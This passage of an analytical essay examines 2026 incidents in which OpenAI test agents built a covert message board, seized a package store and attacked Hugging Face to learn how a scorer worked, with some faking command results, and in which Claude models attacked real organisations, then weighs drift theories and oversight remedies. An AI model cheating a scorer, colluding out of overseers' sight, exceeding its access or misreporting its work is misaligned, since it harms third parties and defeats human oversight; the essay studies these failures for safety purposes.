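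Being blocked may not explain the whole difference. An agent stops once it solves its task, so one that can't solve it has longer to come across the message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The agents also had no good way to give up. Having that option had made GPT-5 take shortcuts much less often.

Much of the agents' effort didn't even help them cheat. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the July message board. They kept working because they had read ExploitGym's published paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, but OpenAI's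 version of the test didn't check this.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI also described the test environment as "highly isolated" in that statement and did not mention the warnings of May and June.

### What the repair left in place

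Responders rebuilt the package store to close the route by which agents had gained administrator control. The rebuild also wiped the old message board, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that the company released on the same day as the technical report.

Wiping the board removed the agents' messages, but a model can also retain a shortcut it learned in training. The internal research model had trained while the board and the route to the internet were open, and rebuilding the store did not change the model. Agents reached the internet again soon after the tests restarted. Later on 8 July they set up a new board by a method the repair had not blocked.

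OpenAI thinks training probably made the agents more likely to think of an unofficial message board. It found rare cases in earlier training where agents had improvised ways to communicate, perhaps because other tasks had taught them to cooperate through an official tool. METR's account suggests that the agents could also have come up with the idea on their own. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered other agents when they noticed them fetching packages from the same store. OpenAI could test how much training mattered by giving the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after the first board appeared.

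If training did carry the behaviour forward, the repair of 5 and 6 July could not have been enough, however well staff did it. They would also have had to ask what the model had learned while the hole was open, but those who did not know about the message board had little reason to.

### Did OpenAI's staff accept the risk?

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that staff saw agents communicating more than once, let the work continue, and did not tell the people in charge. It concludes that "no one thought it was a big deal."

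The events of 27 June fit much of Vaughan's sequence. A signal appeared, responders reviewed it, on-call staff advised that the run could continue, and something worse happened within a week. Staff may also have had a reason to find the alert unremarkable. ExploitGym is designed to make agents attack software, so a network scan by its agents could have looked like a normal part of the test, much as a foam strike looked "in-family" to NASA. Some of OpenAI's training runs allowed internet access, and others gave agents an official way to talk to each other, so neither activity was unusual in itself.

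One decision, however, cannot show that a group's standard has shifted. OpenAI does not say whether the team that saw the message board in late May told anyone, or whether the on-call staff in June had heard about it. If the on-call staff had not, they were judging the behaviour for the first time. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI would have stopped such a run in April and had grown used to it by June.

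Several researchers told METR's investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which might point to wider tolerance. If those researchers knew this in May or June, far more people had seen the problem than the table suggests. But METR does not report when they found out, and it interviewed them in late July and August, when OpenAI was already searching its old records.

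The response to the outage is evidence against the view that OpenAI had accepted the risk. Staff took the store offline, revoked logins, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Before resuming, OpenAI repaired the fault it had identified, whereas NASA kept flying with a joint it knew was faulty. If, as OpenAI reports, the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, they also cannot have knowingly accepted the risk from it.

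Responders had nevertheless identified the board eight days earlier. The company had the information, but it did not reach the people who needed it, an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. This can happen even when staff have not come to treat deviance as normal.

Snook's model fits only in part. OpenAI had designed the runs to be separate, but the package store connected them, so what one agent learned could quickly affect hundreds of others. However, the shared login was part of the design, whereas Snook's model describes habits that gradually replace written rules. Leveson's asynchronous evolution is a better description, because the models became more capable and persistent while the sandbox kept controls that OpenAI had chosen based on its earlier understanding of the threat.

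OpenAI used automated monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Rasmussen would look for pressure to keep working. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after taking the store offline, and it later said its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". This shows that caution slowed research, but not that anyone was considering the delay on 27 June or 7 July. OpenAI has not published its reasons for either decision.

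The short timescale also counts against a drift explanation. Only 72 days passed between the failed spreadsheet task and the alert of 19 July, compared with more than four years of O-ring damage at NASA. High volume can speed up drift, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone. But people only get used to what they notice, and the published record contains only a few cases of anyone noticing the agents' behaviour. It may have escalated faster than the staff could get used to ignoring it.

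On this evidence, staff's failure to pass on or understand information explains more of the case than normalisation does. The advice of 27 June is still the most likely example of tolerance, because the responders who gave it knew about the message board.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the missed signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should" have. "Should" implies that staff fell short of a standard. But if OpenAI had no clear rule for when to stop a run, the on-call staff may not have broken one, and their decision would not be deviance in Vaughan's sense, however unwise it was. The company has since begun writing such rules.

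Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so more records may come out. The on-call team's messages from 27 June would be the most useful. The case for normalisation would be much stronger if they contained something like "it did this last month and nothing happened", and weaker if they showed that the team thought the test permitted the behaviour.

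### Bad training, weak security or bad luck

Other writers put less weight on how the staff responded. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, another LessWrong essay, emphasises that several models trained while the message board was active, which created a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's own findings largely support this, as do the agents' written reasoning and actions. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still needed a solution. Some agents refused to take part, but METR estimated that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

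In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its agents attacked systems outside their task less than one hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The LessWrong essay on the postmortem objects that the company is mistaking control of the symptoms for a cure. The warning is fair because a model that behaves well only with the right instructions may behave badly when somebody leaves them out, as OpenAI did in these tests. Still, an organisation that wants to prevent another break-in has good reason both to control the symptoms and to seek a cure.

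Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, thinks the underlying problem was ordinary engineering. He argues that OpenAI should have monitored network traffic more closely and kept its records where agents could not alter them. The early history supports him, since the agents used a login that OpenAI had given them for the first message board and needed no clever attack.

His concern about the records also has some support. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose transcripts it examined had faked the results of some commands, although these cases were small and obvious tests. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or runs.

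Haldar's diagnosis fits 27 June less well. The monitoring tool raised an alert and the responders traced it to the right test, but the run continued. Better alarms would have helped little if the people who received them had responded the same way.

Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems will produce some accidents even under flawless management. The article appeared on 17 August, nine days before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings, and quotes an OpenAI vice-president who described the agents as "undetected for weeks". Staff had detected some of the agents' activity at least twice before the outage. Perrow's theory may still explain why nobody foresaw every route the agents would find, but OpenAI's management was not flawless, because the company let a run continue after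 tracing an alert to it.

Training helps to explain why the agents looked for ways out, and weak security helps to explain why they found them, but neither explains why people who had seen the message board left it running.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

The METR and Redwood investigation cannot settle that question. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, after the repair. The investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the warnings and the origins of the behaviour in training.

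OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and said this had affected some of its drafting choices, but it stood by its findings.

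About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could not read all this, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound because the investigators could check them against the stored files, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

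### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left a connection open. Anthropic said neither company had known about the connection.

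In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. At least one test therefore had an open connection about six months before anyone noticed. As with the unnoticed skip mark in the online shop, nobody tolerated this fault, because nobody had seen it. Snook's is probably the older theory that fits best, if any does, since two groups understood the same set-up differently. But Anthropic has not explained how the misunderstanding arose.

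The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not everything they did there. In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had withdrawn that judgement, having rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In the reruns, one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking when given clearer signs that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to the models' recklessness in pursuing their task and to biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

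Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. The model had internet access by design, and nothing was misconfigured.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models and described them in the safety documents it publishes with each release, which is different from quietly tolerating them. It also found that biased reasoning had generally become less common in its released models over time. A critic could still compare this with NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion, since Anthropic knew about a flaw, judged it tolerable and later met a worse version. But to make a case for normalisation, the critic would need to show that Anthropic had allowed more of this behaviour from one release to the next.

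Outside investigators may be able to look for such evidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR had considerably less access at OpenAI, where it was largely unable to examine the weeks of greatest interest.

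## August to December 2026: Telling drift from learning, and measures against drift

An organisation that changes its safety rules may be learning or drifting. In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues proposed a way to tell which is happening at companies that build AI, based on when they change their rules.

### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues trace past disasters to four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger. The second is false assurance, in which people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The third is the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. The fourth is that oversight loses its independence as inspectors come to trust the people they inspect.

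Challenger is one of their three cases. Another is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which began with a stuck valve. Operators had got used to handling minor faults informally, because they could not treat every fault as a possible crisis. These habits worked until several faults occurred together in a way nobody had trained for.

The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after its software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing had given this software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

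Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work but do not show how often they lead to failure.

Their evidence from AI companies is less direct. They cite competition between a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, as a source of production pressure. They argue that companies gain false assurance by treating good test results and trouble-free releases as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. They also cite safety researchers who resigned because they thought their employers put products first, and note that AI companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies.

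Most of this describes conditions in which drift could happen. A company can face fierce competition and still keep its standards, and Barkett and colleagues do not measure whether a standard changed over time. They say the resignations and policy changes are consistent with normalisation and also with organisations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They also concede that AI companies know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

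### Dating the changes

They propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest normalisation. Researchers would collect every version of a company's safety policies, record whether each revision made them stricter or looser, and compare the revision dates with those of safety incidents and rivals' moves. If standards are eroding, they would expect the wording to become more permissive and clauses that let the company adjust to competition to become more entrenched. If the company is learning, they would expect it to refine or strengthen the thresholds at which a model's abilities require extra safeguards.

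One clause in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, is worth following in this way. According to AiNews's summary of the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if the wider AI landscape changes. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, disclose the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards more protective than the industry norm. If later versions dropped these conditions one by one, normalisation would be a more likely explanation than learning.

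The clause also exposes a weakness in the test, because one event can belong to both categories. A rival that releases a dangerous model without safeguards has changed the risks and gained a commercial lead. A company that then relaxes its own rules can cite the changed risks when its actual motive is to catch up with the rival.

Competitive events are also so common that many revisions will follow one by chance. If rivals release important models at random, once a month on average, the chance that at least one release falls within any given two weeks is 1 − e^(−14/30), or about 37 per cent. If a company has revised its policy twice, the chance that both revisions came within two weeks after a rival's release is 14 per cent, even if the releases had no influence. Researchers would need many revisions, probably from several companies, and would have to compare how often they follow a release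 with this background rate.

The test would miss drift that never reaches a written policy. The advice on 27 June to let OpenAI's test run continue changed no document. A growing workload or a reviewer who reads less carefully wouldn't change one either. Publication dates can also mislead, since a company may know about a problem for months before it tells anyone.

A looser rule does not always mean lower standards. If a company drops a check because two years of tests have shown that it catches nothing, the company has learned something. To tell drift from learning, a reviewer would therefore have to examine the evidence behind a revision as well as its direction and date.

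Barkett and colleagues also suggest using former employees' accounts. Several who left between 2024 and 2026 have described standards eroding as releases went out without visible problems. Agreement between independent accounts would strengthen this evidence, but people who resign and speak publicly are more likely to be unhappy with their employer than those who stay.

### Workarounds that keep the system running

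A team inside a company can avoid some of these problems because it can record why it changed a rule. But it may not know about its own workarounds. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) explains this with a sequence that David Woods and Dekker described for new technology in general. The technology brings new abilities, which raise expectations, but it also brings new complications. People work around the complications to meet the expectations. From a distance everything seems to run smoothly, until something happens that their methods cannot handle and others blame "human error".

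Allspaw is writing about people's workarounds. In one of his examples, a developer reviews code that an agent wrote and follows private rules, such as never letting the agent change the login system. Nobody gave the developer time to work these rules out, and they are not on the company's internal website. As the agent produces more code, the developer reads it less closely. When a faulty change gets through, managers conclude that the developer should have caught it.

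In another example, employees edit customer messages drafted by a language model. After a run of messages without serious mistakes, they edit less and their checklists get shorter. Similarly, the managers Starbuck and Milliken described trimmed a precaution after each success. Allspaw constructed all his examples to see whether the sequence was plausible, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs.

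His account also includes unofficial practices that add protection, which a count of agents' shortcuts would miss. An agent that skips the online shop's payment test removes a barrier, while the developer's private rule about the login system adds one. The shop's managers may not know about either. If the developer goes on holiday, the protection from that rule disappears without anyone changing a setting. Before a team tries to eliminate unofficial practices, it should ask its developers which ones are preventing accidents and turn the useful ones into written or built-in rules.

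### Five things a team can measure

A team that uses agents could follow five measures over time:

- **Workarounds per 1,000 tasks.** Someone has to read the logs of randomly chosen tasks, because agents and developers will not report every workaround.
- **The share of workarounds that an agent or developer reported.**
- **The share that led to a changed rule or a fix.** A fix might be repairing the flaky test that caused the trouble.
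- **The age of open exceptions.** An exception here is any departure from a rule that the team has left in place, such as a skip mark.
- **The share of errors that each barrier catches.** The team can plant errors in copies of its software and test each barrier separately.

In this invented example, the online shop's agents seem to be improving.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
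|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted as successful | 88% | 89.5% | 92% |
| Workarounds per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Workarounds that someone reported | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Workarounds that led to a changed rule or a fix | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Median age of open exceptions | 20 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| Planted errors caught by the tests | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| Planted errors caught by the reviewer | 80% | 65% | 45% |

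If the shop counts every workaround as a success, its results appear to improve when they haven't. In the first quarter, 880 of 1,000 tasks succeeded, 20 of them through a workaround. In the third quarter, 920 succeeded, 60 of them through a workaround. Without the workarounds, the total is 860 in both quarters.

A manager who relied on reports would not notice the change. Reported workarounds per 1,000 tasks went from 12 to 14 and back to 12, because people reported a smaller share as the total grew. Meanwhile, the proportion of errors that would get past both the tests and the reviewer rose from 2 per cent to about 14 per cent, assuming the two barriers fail independently.

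The number of workarounds alone cannot distinguish drift from learning. Suppose the third quarter still had 60 per 1,000 tasks, but people reported most of them, half led to a change, and the typical exception was ten days old. The team would probably be discovering that its rules did not suit its agents. It could apply Barkett and colleagues' test to itself by writing down, before each rule change, what new evidence supported it. A series of rules relaxed just before deadlines, with no new evidence recorded, would be a bad sign.

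Small samples can mislead. A reviewer who reads 200 logs a quarter should expect to find about four workarounds in the first quarter and 12 in the third. Even if the rate of workarounds had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Reading 500 logs would make a real change much easier to distinguish from chance, but at ten minutes each it would take 83 hours a quarter. An automatic search for skip marks and edited tests could reduce the work, although it would find only the workarounds someone had thought to look for.

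A manager who has to reduce the number of workarounds can also manipulate the measures by narrowing the definition of a workaround, much as NASA's staff put foam strikes in a reassuring category. The team should keep its definition fixed and occasionally have someone from another team read the same logs.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) also argues for measuring safety over time. It uses "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. Satisfactory results can increase people's reliance faster than the evidence improves, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The article offers a framework and no new data. The shop could look for such a gap by comparing how many planted errors its reviewer catches with how many changes the reviewer approves without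 comment.

### Expiring exceptions, and rules that people bypass

An exception that expires guards against false assurance because a month without problems does not automatically renew it. The shop could let developers skip the payment test for the next 200 releases. After that, the test would block releases again unless someone approved another exception. Counting releases instead of days avoids Alaska Airlines' mistake of letting an interval cover more use as use grew heavier.

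NASA's experience shows that expiry is not enough. The launch constraint on the O-rings required a new waiver for each flight, and Mulloy signed six. A renewal should therefore require evidence that the reason for the exception still holds, and perhaps a signature from someone who did not approve the last one. If the shop has 40 exceptions and reviews each for 15 minutes every month, the reviews will take ten hours a month. An exception that expires during an emergency could also block an urgent repair.

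When people regularly bypass a rule, the team also has to decide whether to enforce it technically, for instance by denying agents permission to edit tests, or rewrite it to allow what people are doing. Either choice closes the kind of gap between written procedure and practice that made the Black Hawk shootdown possible. It also reduces the effect of production pressure, because a developer with a deadline no longer has to choose between following the rule and finishing the work.

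Evidence from hospitals and airlines suggests that enforcing a rule and rewriting it can both go wrong. If a hospital forces nurses to scan unreliable wristband barcodes without fixing them, it will delay patients' medication. Enforcement also takes engineering time and can prevent useful improvisation. Alaska Airlines rewrote its greasing schedule to allow longer intervals, which made the drift official. A team should find out what the rule protects against before it chooses.

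### A way for agents to give up

An agent needs an acceptable way to stop when it cannot finish a task within the rules. Having one removes some of the production pressure on the agent. The best evidence comes from the experiment with impossible coding tasks. The option to stop helped GPT-5 much more than Claude Opus 4.1, however, so each team should test it with its own model.

Aviation has long had an equivalent, since pilots can abandon a landing and try again. The crew of Southwest flight 1455 could have done this at Burbank but did not. Giving an agent a way to stop may also do little if stopping counts against the agent. The shop should record honest stops separately from failures and should not judge a model only by how many tasks it finishes.

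Someone then has to deal with the unfinished work. If agents stop on 5 per cent of 2,000 tasks a month, and each unfinished task takes a developer 20 minutes, developers spend about 33 hours a month on them. Agents may also give up on tasks they could have completed, so the team should retry a few of the unfinished tasks to check.

### Reporting without blame

No-fault reporting addresses structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in American aviation report problems for analysis without being blamed. Such a channel might help in cases like that of the nurses, who took problems to trusted colleagues rather than to anyone who could fix them. The Georgetown study of airlines' near misses offers some indirect support, but it did not compare airlines with and without no-fault reporting. Barkett and colleagues give no figures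 for how much the aviation system has reduced accidents.

Voluntary reports cannot replace the log readings, because a rise in reports may mean more workarounds or more trust in the reporting system. Sorting the reports also takes time. Protection from blame must have limits, or someone could report a reckless act to escape its consequences.

Reporting solves only part of the problem. In all three of Barkett and colleagues' cases, someone raised concerns and was overruled, and both steps followed proper procedure. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that companies formally record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and allow it to be escalated to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to deliver.

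### Authority to stop

Barkett and colleagues also want someone to have the authority to halt a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. This addresses both production pressure and weakened oversight. They would require proof of safety before a release moves to its next stage, so that work stops by default when the evidence is missing.

The 737 MAX case shows the danger of having the people who check a product depend on those who make it. It is weaker evidence that independent checks would have prevented the crashes, because a separate inspector may lack the knowledge to spot a fault. NASA's safety staff had no means to run their own tests, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in advanced AI accumulates inside the companies that build it. An independent checker therefore needs access and money as well as the power to refuse approval.

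The shop could give a developer from another team the right to stop releases. Each false alarm might waste half a day's work, and managers will be tempted to blame the person who raised it. If the shop records these stops, it can see whether the developer uses the power too freely or no longer uses it.

### OpenAI's attempt at correction

In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tried several of these remedies on a much larger scale. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

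OpenAI attributed the changes to the break-in and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its existing policy required enough safeguards during development at that level, whether or not it planned to release the model. Both are new safety information, so the pause would count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent.

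Competition was pushing the other way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, and that both companies were heading towards stock market listings. A listing makes the test harder to apply, because a company preparing to sell shares has commercial reasons both to look safe and to move fast.

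Other evidence from the same week is harder to classify. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. This could weaken oversight or bring it closer to the work, depending on whether those groups have the time and authority to carry out the duties.

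The most important change in August made pausing the default when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alarm had the highest priority and nobody had dismissed it as false,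 staff missed their own limit by about two hours.

One slow response does not establish drift, and OpenAI's next steps suggest the opposite. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers. Limited internet access was enough to prompt this pause in September, whereas a run in June had continued after agents scanned the internal network.

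OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that output also stops if the system itself fails. This works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The system would have saved time in September only if staff had already decided to stop and were struggling to do so. If they spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, the 30-minute limit matters more.

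On 18 November OpenAI brought its rules together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for everyday work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on automatic checks.

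These reviews resemble the staged releases that Barkett and colleagues recommend, but the authority to stop is less independent than they would like. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The November rules keep both the group and the committee.

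OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before it continues its most advanced training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, describes full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power as an aspiration. Written arguments would give investigators something to check, as the 0.090-inch erosion limit did at NASA. They could also become a formality if the teams that want to continue training write them and nobody outside those teams looks for mistakes.

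OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored, and it admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Rasmussen would expect the pressure to reduce that cost to grow as more time passes since the break-in. A better test of whether OpenAI has learned will come when someone proposes monitoring a smaller share of the work after a year without an incident, while a rival is ahead.

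### Three dismissals

In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. The framework's disclosure rules depend on employees being willing to speak up. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and if people disagree, the internal safety group decides. OpenAI also investigates failures of its safeguards that caused no harm, which should help it avoid treating near misses as successes.

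On 9 October OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

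The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

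OpenAI needs confidentiality because details of its security weaknesses could help an attacker. A no-fault system does not have to protect someone who passes on such details carelessly. But outside investigators need sensitive information to do their work, and the employees who could help them most may be the ones most at risk of breaking a confidentiality rule.

The dismissals could discourage dissent whichever account is right. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement. An employee who cannot tell what the three did wrong may decide not to talk to METR or put an incident forward. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing examples of what staff may share with outside investigators and letting someone outside management review any dismissal that involves safety work.

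OpenAI could also check whether the fear is justified by comparing how many incidents employees reported and how many its monitors detected, before and after October. If employees reported fewer incidents while the monitors detected as many as before, staff had probably become more reluctant to speak up.
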